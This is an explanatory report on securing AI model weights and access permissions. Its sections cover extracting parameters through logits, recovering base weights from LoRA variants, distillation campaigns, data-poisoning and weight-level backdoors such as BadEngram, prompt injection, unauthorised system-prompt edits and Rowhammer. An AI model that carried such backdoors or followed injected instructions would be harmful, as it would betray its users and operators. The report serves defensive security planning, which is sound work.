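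Side channels are usually too slow to leak a large model's weights, but they can leak the decryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long.

RAND's interviewees also warned about "break glass" accounts, which give an administrator or legal department access to almost everything in an emergency. These accounts bypass many other defences, and some of their holders know little about computer security. The agency should therefore include these accounts in its permission table, even if nobody has ever used them.

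Least privilege also leaves an attacker fewer people worth targeting. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of bribing, tricking or hacking any one person who can read the weights, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 63% for 200 people and just under 10% for 20. The 0.5% is invented, and a real attacker would look for the weakest person instead of trying everyone equally, but cutting the number clearly helps. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut it. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

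### Known leaks and prosecutions

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, in March 2023 and about a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and a copy appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had legitimate access to the files. Stricter permissions on the companies' own servers wouldn't have prevented the leaks, because the files had already left those servers.

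The closest thing to a confirmed theft of model weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company discovered one breach on 6 October. In a second breach on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them and gained access to datasets, "other AI-related data" and billing records. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese report on the company's updated notice, adds that the data included incomplete model weights.

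Access to weights doesn't prove that anyone copied them, and an incomplete set may not run. On this evidence, Fireworks had a confirmed breach involving weights, but nobody has shown that the intruders obtained a working model. If the weights belonged to a fine-tuned variant of a public model, the missing part might have been free to download.

The first breach involved misuse of internal credentials. 林 lists removing unnecessary privileges among the company's remedies, so some accounts evidently had more access than they needed. The same report links the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell unauthorised access to language models. Criminals need working accounts for this, not copies of the weights, so the intruders may not have been after the weights.

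Prosecutors have had more success with other AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It was the Justice Department's first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists chip designs and the software and networking technology for large computing clusters, but no weights. The verdict shows that an insider could take AI secrets out of a major technology company over many months. It doesn't establish whether his job required access to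 all of them, so it's hard to tell how much least privilege would have helped.

Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports a newer case, still unproven, in which federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns confidential conversations, not model files.

No court appears to have convicted anyone of stealing a leading model's weights. That is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never find out. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

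### ModeLeak: two permissions that were too wide

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes a test that the security company's Unit 42 researchers ran on Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. They attacked only their own test project and found two ordinary permissions that gave far more access than their names suggested.

One permission let users create custom training jobs. Each job ran under an account belonging to the service, and by default that account could read and write all the storage in the customer's project and read every table in its database. A user allowed only to start jobs could therefore run code with the account's permissions and reach all of that data. Tymshare's compiler had the same basic fault, because its users could also benefit from permissions meant only for the program.

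The other was permission to deploy a model. On Vertex AI, a deployed model could include software as well as weights, so a malicious model could run its own code under the account that served predictions. That account could read the files of every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for those language models, but the account could still read their adapters. Its permissions were read-only, which helps prevent tampering but not theft.

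An outside attacker would not have needed an account with the victim, because they could have published a malicious model and waited for an engineer to download and deploy it.

Google fixed both flaws after the researchers reported them. Palo Alto Networks also advises customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, to keep test systems separate from live ones and to check every model before deployment. These steps make it less likely that a malicious model will be deployed. Narrowing the serving account's permissions matters at least as much, because it still works when the check misses a malicious model. In the agency's permission table, each serving process can read the base model and one approved adapter. A malicious model in one team's process would expose that team's adapter, but not those of the other 11 teams.

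### Why fine-tuned variants are easier to steal

Copying 2 terabytes of frontier weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. Copying the agency's adapter takes only seconds and could easily look like an ordinary file transfer, so limits on how much data can leave a network are much less useful for adapters.

There are also more adapters to protect. If each of the agency's 12 teams had one adapter, and each adapter had the 23 copies counted earlier, the agency would have 276 copies before any backups, and a thief would need only the least protected one.

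Organisations probably store variants less carefully too. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. An agency with one machine-learning engineer and no specialist security team is unlikely to do better than a company whose main asset is its weights. Fine-tuning also tends to happen on development machines, where staff want to try things quickly. The second Fireworks breach reached such machines. Companies that host variants for thousands of customers are also attractive targets, because one account with too much access can expose many customers.

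A fully fine-tuned variant is not easy to steal, because it is as large as its base model. Variants also attract fewer attackers, since a state that wants a leading model has no reason to take an adapter for summarising case files. The agency should worry more about the people and companies the files are about. They might have the money to hire a hacker or bribe an administrator, which would put them in OC2 or OC3.

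## Learning a model's parameters without copying the file

Parameter disclosure means learning some or all of a model's parameters without copying its files. An attacker might work them out from the model's answers or from other models the owner made from it.

Many writers call recovering a model's parameters "extraction", but they also use the word for two other attacks. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model, with its own weights, to imitate the first one's answers. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to repeat text it was trained on, such as a passage from a case file. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classes both parameter recovery and imitation as "functionality extraction". RAND lists encrypting the weights and limiting who can open them as a control against both "model theft" and "model extraction".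 That control works against theft, but extraction through queries doesn't require opening the model's files.

### What the output scores reveal

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list, h, is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score, or logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

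A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so it computes 32,000 scores from 8,192 numbers, and the scores can't all vary independently. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this constraint to recover parameters from commercial models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported much the same finding.

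In a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, the attacker can see the scores for each prompt but not the weights.

| Token | Weights in the last layer | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 plus the score for prompt 2. The scores for any further prompt are also a weighted sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so the attacker knows that the width is 2. In symbols, the table of scores Q equals WH, where each column of H is the hidden state for one prompt. The rank of Q (its number of independent columns) can't exceed the width h, and it reaches h once the attacker has tried enough varied prompts.

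The scores for prompts 1 and 2 also give each token a pair of numbers: (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 5) for D. These pairs are related to each other in the same ways as the true weights, though the values differ. For example, C's pair is the sum of A's and B's, just as C's weights are. The attacker has recovered W multiplied by an unknown 2 by 2 matrix. They can't determine that matrix from the scores alone, because a model with this version of W and suitably adjusted hidden states would give identical answers.

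In a real model, rounding errors keep any column from being an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

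### Getting the scores from a commercial service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every token's score. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, an amount it added to the scores of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely.

An API that let users bias tokens and returned the top five log-probabilities gave an attacker enough to recover the model's score for every token. In each query, the attacker adds a large bias to four tokens so that they appear in the top five with the token that would normally come first. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so the attacker only has to correct for the known bias. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the model's width, h, takes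 fewer queries because the attacker needs scores for slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
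| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues separately guessed a width of 4,096 for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their estimate is less certain because their data gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They suspected that corrupted outputs had inflated this figure, so they chose the nearest power of two.

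The attack recovers only a model's last layer, not a working model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose calculations aren't linear.

It would also tell an attacker nothing new about the agency's model, because the base model's last layer is public and the adapter changes only the attention and feed-forward matrices. The risk would be greater if the agency had kept the public model unchanged and trained only a new last layer to sort cases by urgency. An attacker could then run the public part on their own computer to get the hidden states, and use the scores to solve exactly for the last layer, the only private part of the model. In the toy example, anyone who knows that the first two hidden states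 are (1, 2) and (3, 1) can turn A's pair back into its true weights, (1, 0).

### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested letting users see log-probabilities or set a bias, but not both in the same query. This would make the attack about ten times as expensive, but not impossible. An attacker who can set a bias but can't see log-probabilities can keep adjusting the bias until a different token comes first. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when both features were available.

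Finlayson and colleagues think OpenAI was relying on that inefficiency, and they doubt it is enough. Once someone has mapped the space that a model's scores lie in, anyone with the map can reconstruct a full set of scores from far fewer queries. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate 800 queries per prompt instead of 20,000 when log-probabilities are available, and a similar reduction when they aren't. Removing the bias setting altogether would have stopped every method they knew of.

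By 2026 most services returned only the top 5 or 20 log-probabilities, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). Without a bias setting, an attacker who sees that the top 20 tokens have 99% of the probability can't tell how the remaining tokens share the other 1%. The same paper cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who sees every probability can extract certain kinds of model efficiently, so providers have good reason to keep the limit. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, still uses the 2024 attack as its example of recovering exact parameters from a commercial model.

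### Reconstructing a hidden base model from its variants

Parameters can also leak through files that an owner hands out. Suppose a company keeps its base model secret, fine-tunes it with LoRA for several customers and gives each customer a merged model, with the adapter added to the base weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that someone with enough of these merged models can calculate the base weights.

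Each merged matrix equals W + Mᵢ, where W is the shared base matrix and Mᵢ is the change made by one customer's adapter. The attacker knows neither, but does know that every Mᵢ has low rank. The attacker first averages the merged matrices to get a rough guess at W, then subtracts that guess from each matrix and keeps only the few strongest directions of the remainder as an estimate of Mᵢ. Next, the attacker subtracts each estimate from its merged matrix and averages the results to get a better guess at W. The attacker repeats these steps with each new guess until it stops improving.

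Five variants were enough to recover the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using adapters that the researchers found on a public website. The language model Mistral 7B took 12 variants after ordinary fine-tuning and 8 after a further stage of training on human preferences. The method needs no training data and does not require running the model. On a cluster of desktop GPUs, it recovered Mistral's weights in under five minutes. Attackers don't need to know the adapters' ranks, because they can estimate the ranks by subtracting the merged models from one another.

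Horwitz and colleagues worry mainly about safety, since the recovered base lacks the safety fine-tuning. The recovered base also matters for access control, because an attacker can subtract it from each merged model to get every customer's adapter, including whatever it reveals about that customer's data. Customers who thought they were sharing only their own variant would have exposed one another's adapters.

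The company should therefore count merged variants together when deciding who can read them. One merged model is already a complete working system, but a dozen can be enough to recover the original base and all 12 adapters. An administrator who can read the whole registry has all the variants, as do customers who pool their copies. The company could avoid this by hosting the variants itself, but customers would then have to send it their prompts. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, but suggested changing the training so that an attack would need an impractical number of variants. They didn't test full fine-tuning, which they expect to be the hardest case.

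None of this makes the agency's position worse, because its base is already public.

### The distillation disputes

Distillation does not require access to a model's internal scores, though they help. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms of service generally forbid competitors from distilling those models.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American companies'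 work.

Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's figures for each company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a much larger accusation made against Alibaba in September.

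| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When Anthropic published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, between May and July 2026 | September 2026 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

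In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, reported on an earlier version of the accusation. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who considers distillation a standard technique and thinks Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

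Tian's objection is about motives and legitimacy, so it doesn't settle whether the counts are right. The counts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how it linked accounts to companies. The agencies' advisory supports the general accusation but not necessarily each number. The accusers' conduct is also in dispute. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse US developers of training on data without permission, and Engadget reports that OpenAI said Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

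### Is distillation theft?

Distillation isn't model theft or parameter disclosure, because the imitator doesn't learn any of the original's weights. "Breach of contract, often with fraud" is probably more accurate than "theft". People who call it theft are usually thinking of the developer's investment. Anthropic argues that competitors can use distillation to gain powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. But the developer chose to sell the answers, and plenty of lawful competition also reduces the value of someone else's investment. Fraudulent accounts seem a stronger ground for complaint, because they are deceptive whatever the buyer does with the answers.

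I think guarding the files is still worthwhile even if competitors can buy much of a model's ability, because a stolen file gives the thief the whole model at once, whereas an imitator gets only what the answers reveal. *Caliber* (2026), which studies how to make imitation more expensive, says the imitator aims to match the original on inputs relevant to a particular task, so the imitation may behave quite differently on other inputs. The imitator also needs a model to train, the computing to train it and continued access to the original. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic could see that happening and try to stop it, but a thief with the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

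Distillation weakens the case for spending money only on protecting the files. A company that mainly fears competitors should also pay for people and software to monitor its serving endpoint. Imitation is less of a threat to the agency because only cleared staff can query its model. An employee who saved thousands of the model's case summaries could train a passable imitation on them, but leaking the summaries themselves would be more serious.

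### Output detail and query volume as permissions

Permission to query a model should therefore specify how much each answer reveals and how many answers a principal can collect. Four features need separate permissions, and honest users lose something when a provider removes any of them.

| Feature | What it gives an attacker | What honest users lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Scores for recovering the last layer; better training data for an imitation | A measure of the model's confidence; a way to detect changes to the model |
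| Logit bias | Scores for tokens outside the top few | Control over which words the model uses |
| Embeddings | Possibly the hidden state itself | Search and sorting by meaning |
| High query volume | Enough answers to train an imitation | Large jobs, such as summarising an archive |

Token probabilities help customers detect unannounced changes to a model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if a model's scores move into a different space, the provider has probably retrained it. They consider this a reason to keep offering token probabilities. Adding random noise to the scores would hinder an attacker but make the scores less useful to everyone. A provider could also change the model's architecture so that its scores no longer lie in a small space, but that generally requires training a new model.

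Some customers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would block their attack while preserving some of these uses.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and some services return embeddings so that customers can search their documents. If the numbers come straight from the hidden state, customers can find the model's width by counting them. Someone who could also see the scores for the same text could solve for the last layer exactly, as with the public model and private last layer. Using a separate, smaller model for embeddings would avoid this, but the service would have to run a second model.

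Query volume is the hardest to limit fairly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in an attack can look ordinary, so a provider has to look for patterns across many requests. But *Caliber* warns that heavy legitimate use overlaps with distillation in both volume and content. Anthropic's figures show how spreading queries across accounts helps attackers. The campaign it alleged in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, which an enthusiastic customer could easily reach. The traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A daily limit per account might have caught the second campaign but not the first.

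To enforce limits across accounts, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the US agencies recommend looking for, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum. The agencies also suggest giving suspected imitators altered answers or a less capable model without telling them. That could make the data less valuable, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. Monitoring also can't stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as much harder to block than direct attacks.

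The agency can set stricter limits with little disruption because it knows every user by name and nobody can open a second account. Its permission table already withholds token probabilities from case workers, who don't need logit bias or embeddings to read a summary either. If they typically send 50 prompts a day, a limit of 200 would rarely inconvenience them, and a manager could raise it for a week for anyone who has an archive to process.

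## Changing a model's behaviour through its weights, settings or software

Behaviour manipulation is an unauthorised change to what a model does, made through its weights, adapters, settings or serving software. It is a failure of integrity, whereas theft and parameter disclosure are failures of confidentiality, so a system that prevents those can still allow manipulation. Even if the agency encrypts its registry, someone with write permission can replace an adapter they can't read. The storage system encrypts the new file as it did the old one, and the serving program decrypts and loads it as usual. The agency's case workers then get their summaries from a different model, even though no secrets have leaked.

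Guidance on protecting weights tends to focus on keeping them secret. RAND mentions manipulation in its list of controls for deployed weights, but nearly all the threats it matches to those controls are forms of theft or extraction. It also recommends version monitoring, which is more useful against manipulation because it can show that a file has changed.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a letter in a case file might contain an instruction to leave out a bank transfer. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the model, its settings or its software, so controls on those permissions can't prevent the attack. The effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the agency later trains on the letter.

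### Seven places to make a change

An attacker could change the agency's model at seven points between the case files and a finished answer. Below, "hash" means a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

| Point of change | Permission that guards it | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Write to the training set | The files differ from the set that the second reader approved |
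| Fine-tuning job | Start jobs and choose their base model, code and settings | The job's record lists an input that nobody approved |
| Adapter | Write to the registry or attach adapters | The adapter's hash differs from the approved one |
| Stored checkpoint | Write to checkpoint storage | The hash differs from the one recorded when the job saved the file |
| System prompt and decoding settings | Edit the service's configuration | The live text or values differ from the approved copy |
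| Serving code | Install or update software on the serving machines | File hashes differ, or the server contacts unfamiliar addresses |
| Memory at run time | Run programs on the same GPU, or administer the machine | Memory errors increase or answers suddenly fail, while the files on disk still match |

Most of these signs are comparisons with an approved copy. They only help if the attacker can't also edit that copy.

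### Training data and the fine-tuning job

The most worrying change is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the software company Semgrep, planted one in an open model for less than $100 by fine-tuning it on poisoned examples, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She first taught the model to switch coding conventions even when told not to, then to write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the work took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

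Ten poisoned examples are hard to find by sampling. Say the agency's training set has 5,000 examples and a second cleared person reads 200 chosen at random. The chance that she sees at least one of the ten is about 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. For a 95% chance she would have to read roughly 1,300, and she would still have to recognise a poisoned example. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model that summarises case files might need more than ten examples to learn a backdoor, but they suggest that limiting who can write to the training set matters more than spot checks.

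Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a backdoor with a more direct effect, planted by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Its researchers altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. They then ran it through OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program that lets a model work on the files in a software project. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The attack also required the model to have access to credentials, which the agency's summariser doesn't need.

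A fine-tuning job also runs code, and many models come with their own. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that tampered model code was enough to steal secrets, such as passwords for software services and personal identifiers, from the fine-tuning data, even when the owner trained offline on local machines. Earlier attacks that poisoned the pretrained weights could capture ordinary language but failed on random-looking secrets like these. The agency should therefore approve a job's code as carefully as its base model, and have the job record the hash of each.

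### Adapters and stored checkpoints

Someone who can write to the registry can change a model's behaviour without touching its training data. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a single adapter to backdoor each of five open models with different architectures. The altered models put malicious code into every edit they made to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task in the test. The trigger was the project itself, so a tester who never asked for kernel edits would have seen nothing wrong.

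An attacker can also edit the base model, and may need to change very little of it. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied newer models that have a large table of learned values alongside their usual layers. The model looks up entries in the table for each short run of tokens, and a small set of "fusion" weights controls what those entries contribute to the calculation. The researchers tried to confine a backdoor to this part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million fusion weights, or 0.019% of the model's parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged, including the table.

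The researchers trained two altered copies of the model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a meaningless trigger phrase, and otherwise to behave as before. They tested one copy on 115 requests from HarmBench and the other on 50 from AdvBench, both public collections, with wording designed to get round the model's refusals. The table shows how often the answers were actually harmful.

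| Model and prompt | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another model judged the answers, and a human reviewer disagreed with its judgment on only two of the 165 triggered answers. The samples are small, with standard errors of about 5 and 7 percentage points, and the trigger failed on roughly half of the HarmBench requests. But an attacker who can try several times doesn't need the trigger to work every time. A second trigger phrase, trained in the same way, had a 67% success rate.

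To find out how such a backdoor works, Fogel and colleagues also built a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters, in which the trigger worked 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the memory component's output with the original model's output, the rate fell to almost zero, even though the trigger was still in the prompt. This is good evidence that the tiny model's backdoor ran through the memory component, but they didn't repeat the test on the large model.

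The altered weights take up about 66 MB at 16 bits each. They replace existing numbers, so the size of the model's files doesn't change. A check that covered only the main layers, or only the table, would pass, so the agency would have to hash every file. Write access to the base model's folder lets an attacker change the model for all 12 case teams at once, so the folder needs close guarding even though anyone can download the model.

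### System prompts and decoding settings

The system prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities, are much easier to edit than weights, and changing them can still do serious damage. For example, if someone lowered the agency's limit on answer length, summaries might stop before they covered the last documents in a file. Comparing the settings with the approved copy would reveal the change immediately, but a case worker reading a shortened summary might not notice it.

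In May 2025, Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot on the social network X, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to xAI, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change got around the company's review process for prompt changes, according to xAI's statement, which is reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

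xAI didn't name the person or explain how they avoided the review. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in a reply to a user, but a chatbot's account of its own operator is not evidence. The statement does promise new measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that at least one of them previously could. A rule requiring review is much weaker than a system in which only the release program can write to the live prompt.

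xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the chatbot briefly censored some sources in that incident. Any changes xAI made after February did not prevent the May edit.

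xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders review official changes, but it would reveal an unauthorised one only if the published text always came from the live service. Monitoring would probably have caught the May edit quickly, since users noticed the strange answers themselves. An edit that made the agency's summaries slightly kinder to one company would be much harder to notice from the answers alone.

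### Serving code

Ordinary software sits between the user and the weights, including a template that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the format the model expects. Someone who changes the template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights or the stored system prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through such files. Its evaluation followed what it calls common practice, where publishers sign the weights or the packaged software but treat templates and configuration files as text that anyone may adjust. Signing and checking the whole release would have stopped the attack.

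Code that comes with a model can also attack the computer that loads it. In spring 2026, someone copied the description of Privacy Filter, an open model from OpenAI, onto a similarly named page on Hugging Face and added a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy. The program fetched its instructions from another website, so the attackers could change what it did without changing any file on the page. A server that could contact only approved addresses could not have fetched those instructions.

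### Memory while the model runs

An attacker may be able to change weights in GPU memory without any permission over the model, using a method called Rowhammer. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits. Researchers had studied this for years in ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, an A6000, and found eight bits that could be flipped.

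They then attacked five image-recognition models that stored their weights at 16 bits. They tried four of the flips 50 times each on every model, hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips cut average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, while the other two made almost no difference.

The results differ because the flipped bits sit in different parts of the number. Five of the 16 bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A single weight enlarged this much was enough to ruin a model. The two harmless flips fell in the bits that hold the number's finer digits.

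This attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same GPU as the victim, taking turns with it, and the GPU's error correction is off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. Their attack broke the models but did not control what the models did instead, though they cite attacks on ordinary processors that used bit flips to plant backdoors. On the A6000, error correction used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which they considered acceptable.

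A more recent paper, *GPUThor* (2026), reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs and concludes that error correction, NVIDIA's main recommended defence, is insecure. It also cites attacks that used GPU bit flips to gain control of the whole system. That control would let an attacker rewrite weights deliberately. The agency should still turn on error correction, but stopping other departments' programs from taking turns on the GPU that holds its model is a better defence.

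Checking the files on disk does not detect this kind of change, because the files are still correct. The agency could instead send the model a few prompts with known answers every few minutes, which would catch damage as severe as Lin and colleagues caused. Reloading the model would repair the damage.

### How signing works

Signing lets a serving machine check that the files it is about to load are the ones somebody approved. It starts with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The agency could make signing part of its release process.

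1. The release program hashes every file in the release, including the base model, adapter, template, system prompt, decoding settings and serving code.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, along with a version number.
3. After two people approve the release, a signing device applies a private key to the manifest and produces a signature. Only someone with that key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
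4. Before loading the model, each serving machine checks the signature with a public key that an administrator installed earlier.
5. The machine hashes its own copies of the files and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, it refuses to start and alerts the security staff.

Hashes alone wouldn't be enough. *Caleta* (2026), which describes software for running models locally, points out that the security of a hash check depends on where the expected hash came from. If the agency kept the adapter's hash in the registry next to the adapter, an attacker who could replace one could replace both. Someone who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter and checked it against a hash from the same page would have found that they matched. A signature from OpenAI would have been harder to fake, as long as the person checking it already had OpenAI's real public key.

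The private key therefore needs more protection than the files. A fine-tuning engineer who held it could sign her own adapter, and a registry administrator who held it could replace any file and sign the replacement. The agency should keep the key in a device that signs on request but never reveals it, and let only the release program make requests.

A publisher with users all over the world must also prove that a public key is its own. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an industry standard, supports three signing methods. The publisher can use a bare key, which users have to obtain safely themselves. It can use a chain of certificates, in which an authority that users already trust vouches for the key. Or it can use "keyless" signing, which ties the signature to a login identity so that the publisher doesn't have to guard a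 key for years. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue under this standard.

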